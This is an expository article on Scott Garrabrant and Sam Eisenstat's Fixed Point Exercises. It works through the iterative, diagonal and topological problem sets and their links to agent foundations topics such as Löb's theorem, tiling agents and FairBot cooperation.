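# Scott Garrabrant's Fixed Point Exercises as a training path into agent foundations

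## What are the Fixed Point Exercises, and whom are they for?

The Fixed Point Exercises are 36 mathematical problems that Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat published in November 2018 for people who wanted to enter agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research. A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. For example, 2 is a fixed point of f(x) = x/2 + 1, because 2/2 + 1 = 2. The problems take readers through proofs of the best-known theorems that guarantee such points exist.

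Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013. Agent foundations research seeks exact mathematical accounts of an agent's reasoning, decisions and goals, as groundwork for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. MIRI's top priority later became public communication and policy, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that such research would yield significant results in time.

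### Why an agent meets the equation f(x) = x

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and any model she builds has to include both her and the model itself.

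The equation comes from this last difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping a road that is still under construction, where the builders can see the map and what they build depends on it. If f(x) is the road they build when the map shows x, the map is accurate exactly when f(x) = x. If the builders always contradict the map they see, f has no fixed point, so no map can be accurate.

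Most cases are less adversarial. Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast that a share x of drivers will take a certain bridge. Drivers who read the forecast avoid crowds, so the true share is 0.9 − 0.5x. If the forecast is 90 per cent, only 45 per cent of drivers take the bridge. If it is 60 per cent, 60 per cent take it, and no other forecast is accurate once published. An agent that models a world containing itself is in the same position, except that it must also forecast its own beliefs and choices. Whether it can hold accurate beliefs at all may depend on whether some function has a fixed point.

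### Garrabrant's advice, and the sequence built on it

People sometimes asked Garrabrant what mathematics they should study to get into agent foundations. He answered that he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful, and the later classes much less so. His other answer was to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. Garrabrant thinks these are nearly the same advice, because fixed point theorems appear throughout mathematics. He divides pure mathematics into five subfields, and each has one: Lawvere's theorem in algebra, Banach's in analysis, Brouwer's in topology, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in logic, and Sperner's lemma in combinatorics.

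This is a decent argument for breadth but a weaker one for fixed points in particular, since another theme that ran through all five subfields would give a student the same breadth. Garrabrant gives a reason specific to fixed points when he adds that they are central to how he thinks about agent foundations. He also told readers that the problems are not directly connected to AI safety, and recommended them as preparation for thinking about the research.

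The sequence appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a topic, and on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The contents page, *Fixed Points*, lists the number of exercises as about 30, which is slightly too low. The dates below for the introduction, problem sets and discussion come from LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems* page.

| Part | Date in 2018 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
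| Introduction | 17 November | none |
| Topological exercises | 17 November | 13 |
| Diagonalization exercises | 18 November | 13 |
| Iteration exercises | 22 November | 10 |
| Discussion | 24 November | none |
| Four older research posts | late November | none |

Eisenstat shares the byline of the three problem sets on the AI Alignment Forum's *Fixed Point Theorems* page, while Garrabrant alone wrote the introduction and the discussion. The page's four research posts came from an older forum that had closed. One of them, "Hyperreal Brouwer", is on a somewhat separate topic. The other three, all from 2017, concern whether a space can be rich enough to encode every continuous function from itself to the interval [0,1]. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) posed the question in March, Garrabrant (2017) proposed a stronger version in October, and Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles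 as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, addressed it in November using computability instead of topology.

Garrabrant assumed not much more than a first course in each subject (logic, set theory, topology and computability theory) and expected readers to look up unfamiliar terms. The posts can be taken in any order. He suggested that a local MIRIx group (one of the study groups that gathered around MIRI's research) could work through the problems together, and so do some mathematics instead of only reading papers. Someone working alone could post questions when stuck. Others could treat the list as a set of goals and learn the introductory material each problem needed. Readers could also skip the problems, read the discussion, learn the theorems from Wikipedia and go on to MIRI's papers, though the discussion opens with a warning that it spoils the exercises. To avoid spoilers, commenters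 had to hide even partial solutions behind spoiler tags, and Garrabrant promised strict moderation.

Participants in the AI Summer Fellows Program had already tested the problems and found errors. The 2018 announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program* (colm, 2018), invited applications for a free course in the San Francisco Bay Area from 27 June to 14 July, run by MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. The course had room for 20 to 24 people and offered crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. MIRI staff interviewed the finalists. Testers from such a program were much more committed than the average reader of a web forum.

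### Three families of theorem

Garrabrant sorts fixed point theorems into topological, diagonal and iterative ones, according to how each kind produces its fixed point.

Topological fixed point theorems rely on continuity. Take f(x) = 1 − x² on the interval from 0 to 1. At x = 0 the output is 1, which is above the input, and at x = 1 the output is 0, which is below it. Because f is continuous, its output must equal its input somewhere in between, so a fixed point exists. The argument does not show where that point is (about 0.618), and when a function has several fixed points, it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Brouwer's theorem extends the idea to higher dimensions.

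Diagonal theorems give a function its own description as input. Given f, define g(x) = f(x(x)), which runs x on itself and applies f to the result. Substituting g for x gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. The same trick works in English: "Has eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation" has eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation. That sentence correctly describes its own length without using the word "this". Lawvere's theorem is the general form of the diagonal construction.

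With iterative theorems, you find the fixed point by applying the function repeatedly. For f(x) = −x/2, starting at 8 gives −4, 2, −1, 0.5 and so on towards the fixed point at 0, and any other starting point leads there too. Repetition doesn't always work, though. For f(x) = 1 − x², starting at 0 gives 1, then 0, then 1 again, and never comes near the fixed point at about 0.618.

In his discussion, Garrabrant names places where MIRI's research relies on topological and diagonal theorems. He names none for the iterative theorems, and the applications he gives for them are in optimization, probability and game theory. On that evidence, the iterative set is the least relevant to agent foundations, but it is also the easiest place to start.

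### The iterative set: distance

The first five of the ten iterative problems concern distance. A function f is a contraction if there is a constant q below 1 such that d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ q · d(x, y) for all points x and y, where d is distance. A metric space is a set with distances between its points, and it is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space. Banach's theorem guarantees that every contraction from a complete metric space to itself has exactly one fixed point, and that repeatedly applying f leads to that point from any starting point.

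The function f(x) = x/2 + 1 halves the distance between any two inputs, so q = 1/2. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375, and the distance to 2 halves each time. The general proof, which several readers posted under *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises*, also applies f repeatedly from a starting point. Let c be the length of the first step. The second step is at most qc long, the third at most q²c, and after n steps the remaining steps add up to at most cqⁿ/(1 − q). This bound goes to 0 as n grows, so the terms get arbitrarily close together and, because the space is complete, converge to a limit y. A contraction is continuous, so applying f to every term gives a sequence that converges to f(y). That sequence is the original one without its first term, so it also converges to y, and hence f(y) = y. If z is also a fixed point, then d(y, z) ≤ q · d(y, z), which is possible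 only if d(y, z) = 0, so z = y.

The traffic forecast 0.9 − 0.5x is also a contraction. If the service published yesterday's true share as today's forecast, the forecast would go from 0 to 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and settle at 0.6. If drivers overreacted to the forecast, it could keep swinging forever, even though an accurate forecast existed.

The third problem tests whether the constant q matters. The task is to find a weak contraction, the exercises' term for a function that brings every pair of distinct points closer together but by no fixed proportion, that has no fixed point. A standard answer is f(x) = x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upward. For x < y the outputs differ by (y − x)(1 − 1/(xy)), which is less than y − x. Yet f(x) always exceeds x by 1/x, so f has no fixed point. Applying f repeatedly from 1 gives 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.24 and so on, growing without limit but ever more slowly.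 The shrinking factor 1 − 1/(xy) approaches 1 as the numbers grow, so no single q below 1 works for every pair. *Solving Equations by Fixed Point Iteration (of Contraction Mappings)*, a university text, warns students that the ratio of the distances must be uniformly less than one.

The space must also allow the sequence to continue without converging. One reader commenting on *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises* offered a different answer, the operation that shifts an infinite string of zeros and ones one place to the right. This is a weak contraction, but the answer fails because the shift has a fixed point. If it fills the empty first place with a zero, the string of all zeros does not change.

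Problem four applies Banach's theorem to gradient descent, the method of minimizing a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. To minimize (x − 3)² with step size 0.1, each step replaces x with x − 0.1 · 2(x − 3), or 0.8x + 0.6. This is a contraction with q = 0.8, and its fixed point is the minimum, 3. With step size 1.1, the rule becomes −1.2x + 6.6, and each step overshoots by more than the last. The exercise is to prove the general fact that if a smooth function's curvature stays between two positive bounds, gradient descent with a small enough step is a contraction, and the error falls exponentially. Neural network loss functions do not have this shape, so the guarantee does not apply to training them.

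Problem five concerns Markov chains, systems that move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Suppose the probability of sun tomorrow is 0.9 if today is sunny and 0.5 if today is rainy. If s is the probability of sun today, tomorrow's is 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.4s + 0.5. Starting from a day that is certain to be rainy, the probability of sun goes 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.78, 0.812, approaching a fixed point of 5/6. The exercise is to show the same convergence for any finite chain in which every state can follow every other in one step. One posted solution takes e to be the smallest transition probability and N the number of states. Each state then has probability at least e of coming next, whatever the present state. This shared part cancels when comparing two starting distributions, so each step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − Ne. In the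 weather example this bound is 0.8, which is looser than the true factor of 0.4 but still below 1.

### The iterative set: order

The last five problems use order instead of distance. A function is monotonic if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Suppose Ann starts a rumour and tells Bob, Bob tells Cara, and Dan and Eve talk only to each other. For a set S of people, let f(S) consist of Ann and everyone whom a member of S tells. Adding people to S never removes anyone from f(S), so f is monotonic. Applying f repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {Ann}, then {Ann, Bob}, then {Ann, Bob, Cara}, where it stops changing. It has to stop because an increasing chain in a finite collection can't grow forever, which is problem six.

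The set of all five people is also a fixed point. In it, Dan has the rumour from Eve and Eve has it from Dan, though neither heard it from anyone else. So monotonic functions, unlike contractions, can have several fixed points. The Knaster–Tarski theorem covers monotonic functions from a complete lattice to itself, where a complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The fixed points of such a function also form a complete lattice under the same order, so there is always a least one and a greatest one. For example, a monotonic function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point even if it is discontinuous.

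In problem seven, the reader applies f repeatedly, indexing the steps by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond all the finite ones. At a stage with no immediate predecessor, the reader takes the least upper bound of all earlier stages. There are more ordinals than elements of the lattice, so an increasing chain must stop at a fixed point. For problem eight, let u be the least upper bound of some set of fixed points. Each member x of the set satisfies x = f(x) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is also an upper bound, and u ≤ f(u). The chain starting at u therefore increases until it stops at a fixed point. Any fixed point b above the whole set is above u, and hence above f(u) and every later stage, so the chain stops at the least fixed point above the set. The same argument with the order reversed covers lower bounds.

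Problems nine and ten use the theorem to prove a basic fact about infinite sets, the Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem. It states that if each of two sets A and B can be mapped into the other without sending two members to the same place, then their members can be paired off exactly. Let f be the map from A into B, and g the map from B into A. For a subset S of A, define F(S) = A − g(B − f(S)), where the minus sign removes elements. Enlarging S enlarges f(S), which shrinks B − f(S) and so enlarges F(S). F is therefore monotonic and has a fixed point A′. By the definition of F, g maps the part of B outside f(A′) exactly onto the part of A outside A′. So pairing the members of A′ using f, and the remaining members of A using g in reverse, matches all of A with all of B.

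Let A be the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends, and let B be the same interval without 1. Let f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = x. Then F(S) consists of 1 and half of each number in S. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {1}, then {1, 1/2}, then {1, 1/2, 1/4}, and the first infinite stage contains all the numbers produced this way. The pairing halves each number in that infinite set and leaves every other number in A unchanged, which matches A one-to-one with all of B.

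## What do the diagonalization exercises teach about self-reference?

Nearly all the problems in the second set rely on the diagonal trick of applying a function to itself. Exercise 1 is the best-known case, Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members.

### Cantor's table and Lawvere's theorem

Suppose we assign a subset of {1, 2, 3} to each of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The table shows one such assignment, with a 1 wherever the subset contains the number at the top of the column.

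| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset for 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subset for 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subset for 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each digit gives 1, 0, 1, which is the subset {1, 3}. This subset isn't in the table, because it differs from the first row in the first column, the second row in the second, and the third row in the third. With three numbers you could also find a missing subset by counting, since there are eight subsets and only three rows, but flipping the diagonal works for infinite tables too. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, notes that a larger table would still omit a subset, because each new row has its own diagonal entry.

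In exercises 2 and 3, the reader works out why this worked. Flipping is a function from {0, 1} to itself with no fixed point, and any other function without fixed points would work too. So if a table contained every possible row, every function on its entries would have a fixed point. This is Lawvere's theorem, which appears unnamed in exercise 3. William Lawvere published it in a much more general form in 1969, according to the entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* on the mathematics wiki nLab.

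The proof for sets is short. Let g be a surjection from a set A onto the functions from A to B, and let f be any function from B to B. For each a in A, g(a) is a function on A, so it can take a itself as input. Define h(a) = f(g(a)(a)). Since h is a function from A to B and g is surjective, some a′ in A satisfies g(a′) = h. Then g(a′)(a′) = h(a′) = f(g(a′)(a′)), so g(a′)(a′) is a fixed point of f. In the table, h is the diagonal with f applied to every entry, and a′ is the row where h appears, so the entry where that row crosses the diagonal must equal f of itself.

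If B has two or more elements, some function from B to itself has no fixed point, so no such surjection exists. For ordinary sets, the theorem mostly rules out surjections. It becomes more useful when A only has to cover some of the functions from A to B. Higuchi gives an example in which A and B are both the collection of all sets of whole numbers. Each number encodes an instruction, such as "always output 4" or "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2", so a set of numbers is a set of instructions for turning one set into another. These instruction sets cover every function in which each member of the output depends on finitely many members of the input, and adding members to the input never removes any from the output. By Lawvere's theorem, all of those functions have fixed points.

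### Halting and the circle

Exercise 4 applies the argument to programs. Let A be the set of all strings of text, and consider only the computable functions from strings to {true, false}. A computable surjection g would be a program that takes two strings, a and b, always stops, and returns the value of g(a) on b. But then h(a) = not g(a)(a) would also be computable, so h would equal g(a′) for some a′. That would make g(a′)(a′) a fixed point of negation, which has none, so g can't exist.

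Exercise 5 shows that halting is undecidable. Suppose a program halt(x, y) could always tell whether program x eventually stops on input y. For any computable true-or-false function r, we can write a program that runs r on its input, stops if the answer is true and loops forever if it is false. This program stops exactly when r gives true, so its row in the table of halt is r. The table would then contain every computable true-or-false function, which exercise 4 ruled out. The contradiction comes from requiring halt to answer every time. Higuchi stresses that a program able to run every other program is no problem, since it may itself run forever.

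In exercise 6 the functions are continuous and B is a circle. Turning the circle by 90 degrees is continuous and moves every point, so no space X has a continuous surjection onto the continuous functions from X to the circle. Lawvere's theorem requires a map that reaches every function exactly. nLab describes a sequence of functions from the whole numbers to the circle that comes arbitrarily close to every such function, even though the circle has rotations without fixed points. If B is the interval [0,1], the argument gives no contradiction, because every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. The converse Lawvere problem is whether some space X has a continuous surjection onto the continuous functions from X to [0,1].

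### Programs that contain themselves

Exercise 7 is to write a quine, a program that prints its own source code. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap (%r) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The template serves as both instruction and data, just as g serves as both function and argument in g(g).

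Exercise 8 asks for a program that applies a given function to its own source. Replacing `s %% s` in the first line with `(s %% s)[::-1]`, and `s % s` in the second with `(s % s)[::-1]`, produces a program that prints itself backwards. The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem, which states that every computable way of altering programs leaves some program's behavior unchanged, though it may change that program's text. In Higuchi's example, the alteration replaces each program in a numbered list with the next one, so some program in the list behaves exactly like the one after it, even though the two have different numbers.

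Garrabrant says quines show why it makes sense for an agent to reason about itself at all. Two lines of Python can contain a complete description of themselves, even though this seems to require an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. Quines don't fully solve embedded agency, because a complete description of the rest of the world still won't fit inside the program.

### From the diagonal lemma to Löb's theorem

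Exercises 9 to 12 are about sentences of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel gave every formula a number, so that formulas about numbers can also describe formulas. The diagonal lemma states that for any property φ that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ such that Peano arithmetic proves ψ equivalent to "the number of ψ has property φ".

To build ψ, let d(n) be the number of the sentence you get by substituting n for the variable in formula number n. Let β(n) be the formula "d(n) has property φ", let b be the number of β, and let ψ be β(b). Then ψ is the sentence "d(b) has property φ", and d(b) is the number of ψ itself, because substituting b into β gives ψ.

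Write □X for the arithmetical sentence that X has a proof in Peano arithmetic. (The exercises write Bew(X), from the German for "provable".) Exercise 11 supplies three facts:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves X, it also proves □X.
2. Peano arithmetic proves □X → □□X.
3. Peano arithmetic proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).

The first is easy to confuse with X → □X, a stronger principle that would lead Peano arithmetic to prove its own inconsistency.

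Exercise 10 is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "G is not provable". If Peano arithmetic proved G, it would also prove □G, by the first fact, which contradicts G. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it doesn't prove G. The three facts let us formalize this argument in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then G is not provable". Since "G is not provable" is equivalent to G, if Peano arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would also prove G and so be inconsistent.

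Löb's theorem generalises this. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □S → S ("if S is provable, then S") for some sentence S. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence X equivalent to □X → S ("if X is provable, then S").

| Line | Peano arithmetic proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X → (□X → S) | choice of X |
| 2 | □(X → (□X → S)) | fact 1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □X → □(□X → S) | fact 3, from line 2 |
| 4 | □(□X → S) → (□□X → □S) | fact 3 |
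| 5 | □X → □□X | fact 2 |
| 6 | □X → □S | lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □X → S | line 6 and the assumption □S → S |
| 8 | X | line 7 and the choice of X |
| 9 | □X | fact 1, from line 8 |
| 10 | S | lines 7 and 9 |

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S" only when it already proves S. If S is the false statement 0 = 1, that sentence states that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Löb's theorem gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

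Exercise 12 is Tarski's theorem that arithmetic has no formula True for which True(ψ) is equivalent to ψ for every sentence ψ. If such a formula existed, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", and L would then be equivalent to its own negation. The sentence G causes no contradiction, because a sentence can be true without being provable. Higuchi adds that arithmetic can still have a truth predicate for a restricted part of its language, and that a stronger language can define truth for all of it.

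In the last exercise, readers think about how the earlier problems relate. Lawvere, in a 2007 interview that nLab quotes, called Gödel's and Tarski's theorems consequences of "some very simple algebra". That is fair for the diagonal step, but Higuchi warns that Gödel's second theorem needs more than Lawvere's theorem with new labels. The exercises support this, because readers couldn't finish the proof of Löb's theorem without the three facts about provability.

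### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor has to decide whether to trust the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent tiles if it creates successors like itself, which create more in turn. The short LessWrong entry *tiling agents* equates trust, for agents that reason by deduction, with a formal proof that everything their successors conclude will be true.

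Suppose an agent acts only after proving in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe, and considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't predict the successor's actions one by one, or it would have little use for a successor, but it knows the successor will have proved each one safe. To conclude that the actions are safe, the agent needs "if 'a is safe' is provable, then a is safe" for every action a. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this only for actions it already proves safe. If Peano arithmetic proved it for all actions, it would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

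Löb's theorem rules out blanket trust in a successor that uses the same theory or a stronger one, but an agent can still certify a weaker successor or prove particular actions safe. For example, an agent with extra axioms stating that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true could approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. That successor would then need a still weaker one, and each generation could prove less than the last. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the obstacle more broadly, as forbidding full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

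Some researchers have kept the logic and changed what the agent must prove. In *Working through a small tiling result*, the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. It can know this from the successor's design. According to the post, the method is likely to be brittle. To conclude that the successor is safe, one still has to trust the theory from outside.

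Others have replaced proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong gave no positive result, but they sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. One demanding assumption is that the agent knows exactly which option its future self will find best. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* show that an error in this knowledge carries over to the conclusion without growing, but the agent tiles only if the error shrinks to zero as it learns. *Seeking Collaborators* reports only a limited tiling result, due to Eisenstat, for agents whose beliefs come from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

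Löb's theorem also causes problems outside arithmetic. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows what it knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics and standard logics of belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. This happens because the derivation above still works with "the agent knows" in place of "is provable". Since "if S is known, then S" holds for every S, every S follows. The paper offers two replacement logics that block the derivation.

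### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but two such programs defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code.

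FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, though mutual defection might seem likely because each one's move depends on the other's. To see why they cooperate, let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, if C is provable then C is true, and Peano arithmetic can verify this. So it proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

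The two programs don't have to be identical to cooperate. If P is "the first FairBot cooperates" and Q is "the second FairBot cooperates", their definitions give □P → Q and □Q → P. A proof of "P and Q" would provide proofs of both, so □(P and Q) → (P and Q), and Löb's theorem applies again. FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the pair is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching programs. A player who switched to a program that defects would make FairBot defect too, and would get 1 instead of 2.

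All this assumes that each program sees the other's real source code, that Peano arithmetic proves only true things about the programs, and that the programs can search through proofs of any length. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, where defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect against that program, but only because it would find no proof that the program cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PrudentBot therefore makes this second check in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

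Because real programs can't search forever, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limited FairBot to proofs of at most k symbols and showed that two copies still cooperate once k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this, and all of them answered incorrectly at first. The proof follows the derivation of Löb's theorem while keeping count of symbols. Writing down the number k takes only about log k digits, and the self-referring steps grow at a similar rate, so they fit within the limit for large k. This requires that a proof doesn't expand too much when it is described and checked within the system. Critch argued that the expansion should be roughly proportional to the proof's length in real theorem provers, but did not prove this for a particular system.

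Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) closed that gap in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They specified a proof system, proved a weaker but sufficient polynomial bound on the expansion, and checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean 4. They also settled, for their system, an open problem about FairBot and its mirror image CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another of the same length and turns FairBot into CupodBot, so the two must make opposite choices when they meet with the same budget. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. When CupodBot meets its own copy, Löb's theorem implies that both find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect.

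It is still difficult for a program to prove that another program's proof search will fail. Suppose an opponent cooperates unless it can prove that it is playing CupodBot. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. But to establish this, FairBot must prove that no proof of up to k symbols exists, and that may take more than k symbols. FairBot cooperates if its proof fits within the limit and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues tie the outcome to an open question about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it has no short contradictions.

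No one has a useful figure for how large k must be. The proof searches are finite but impractical to run, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs do by proving theorems about them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate. Levine also describes an alternative that needs no proofs, in which a program simulates its opponent and responds to what it does. The program acts without simulating on a small random share of occasions, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

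## How do Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems make self-referring beliefs consistent?

Negation has no fixed point among the two values true and false, and the proofs of Cantor's and Tarski's theorems both depend on this. Negation does have a fixed point among probabilities, because a statement with probability p has a negation with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is 1/2. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any finite number of probabilities that depend on one another, so long as the dependence is continuous. The 13 topological exercises build up to that theorem and then to Kakutani's, which also allows certain jumps in the dependence.

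### From coloured paths to Brouwer's theorem

Exercise 1 is to prove Sperner's lemma in one dimension. Each point along a path is blue or green, with blue at the left end and green at the right, and the task is to show that an odd number of edges join different colours. If you walk from left to right, the colour changes each time you cross such an edge. After an even number of changes you would be back on blue, so the number must be odd. For example, the path blue, blue, green, blue, green has three changes.

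Exercise 2 is the intermediate value theorem: if f is continuous on [0,1], with f(0) ≤ 0 and f(1) ≥ 0, then f(x) = 0 for some x. If f(1) = 0, then x = 1 works. Otherwise, we cut the interval into n equal pieces and colour each endpoint blue if f is at most 0 there and green if f is positive. By exercise 1, some piece has one end of each colour. These pieces shrink as n grows, and a subsequence of them converges to a single point x, because every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence (the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem). By continuity, f(x) is both a limit of values that are at most 0 and a limit of positive values, so it is 0.

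Exercise 3 applies this to x − f(x) to show that every continuous function f from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, as the earlier example 1 − x² does. The result can fail without the endpoints. On (0,1), f(x) = x/2 has no fixed point because the only candidate is 0, which is outside the interval.

Exercise 4 uses a triangle divided into n² smaller ones, with every vertex coloured red, blue or green. The bottom edge has no red vertices, the left edge no green and the right edge no blue. The bottom left corner is therefore blue, the bottom right green and the top red. The claim is that an odd number of the small triangles have a vertex of each colour.

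The proof counts edges that join blue to green. On the outside of the large triangle, these occur only along the bottom, and by exercise 1 there are an odd number of them. Adding up the blue-green edges of every small triangle counts each inner edge twice and each outer edge once, so the total is odd. A triangle with all three colours contributes one such edge, a triangle with only blue and green contributes two, and any other contributes none. So the number of three-coloured triangles is odd.

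Exercise 6 is to prove that every continuous function f from a triangle to itself has a fixed point. The exercises prove this through maps from a triangle to a disc, but there is a more direct route. Each point of the triangle is a mixture of the three corners, with shares that add up to 1. Each point gets the colour of a corner that has a positive share in it and whose share does not increase under f. Such a corner always exists, because if every positive share rose, the total would exceed 1. Points on the bottom edge have no share of the red corner, so they are never red, and the other two edges also follow the rule in exercise 4.

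So every subdivision contains a three-coloured triangle. As the subdivisions get finer, some of these triangles converge to a point where f increases none of the three shares. The shares still add up to 1 after applying f, so none can decrease either, and the point is fixed. For example, rotating the triangle by a third of a turn changes the shares (a, b, c) to (c, a, b) and fixes only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

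Exercise 7 extends the result to any compact convex set in the plane. Compact means bounded and including its boundary, and convex means containing the straight line between any two of its points. The proof places the set inside a large triangle and defines a map that moves each point of the triangle to the nearest point of the set, then applies f. By the earlier result, this map has a fixed point. The point must lie in the set because f only takes values there, and the first step doesn't move points already in the set, so f fixes it too. Convexity matters because you can rotate a flat ring without fixing any of its points. Exercises 9 and 10 repeat the argument in n dimensions with n + 1 colours, which gives Brouwer's theorem in general.

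### A fixed point that jumps

Exercise 8 shows how little control Brouwer's theorem gives over the fixed point. Let f_t(x) = min(max(x − t + 0.5, 0), 1), which adds 0.5 − t to x and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If t = 0.49, the function adds 0.01, so its only fixed point is 1. If t = 0.51, it subtracts 0.01, so its only fixed point is 0. At t = 0.5, every point is fixed. Although the functions change continuously with t, any rule for choosing a fixed point must jump from 1 to 0 at t = 0.5.

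A tiny error in measuring the function can therefore put the fixed point at the wrong end of the interval. The problem is worse in two dimensions, where some computable continuous functions from the unit square to itself have no computable fixed point.

### Kakutani's theorem and infinitesimals

Kakutani's theorem is about functions whose value at each point is a set. A fixed point of such a function f is a point x that belongs to f(x). For example, if f sends every negative number in [−1,1] to {1}, every positive number to {−1}, and 0 to the whole interval, then its only fixed point is 0.

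You can approximate this function by continuous ones that follow the line −nx, cut off at 1 and −1. As n grows, their graphs approach the graph of f, including the vertical segment at 0. Exercise 11 measures this with the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point on either graph lies from the other graph. Each continuous function has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and some sequence of these fixed points converges to a point x. Then (x, x) is a limit of points on the approximating graphs, so it belongs to the graph of f, which means x is in f(x).

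Exercise 12 shows that this covers every function in Kakutani's theorem, namely those with a closed graph whose values are nonempty convex sets. The hint is to divide the space into small cubes, pick suitable values on each, and join them with straight lines. Convexity keeps the values in between close to permitted ones. If the function above sent 0 only to the two points −1 and 1, its graph would still be closed but it would have no fixed point. Exercise 13 combines the two results to prove Kakutani's theorem.

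The method proves slightly more than Kakutani's theorem. In "Hyperreal Brouwer", Garrabrant gives the example of functions that send (x, y) to (cos nx, sin nx), which wind around a circle faster as n grows. Their limit sends every point of a square to the whole circle. A circle without its interior isn't convex, but exercise 11 still applies.

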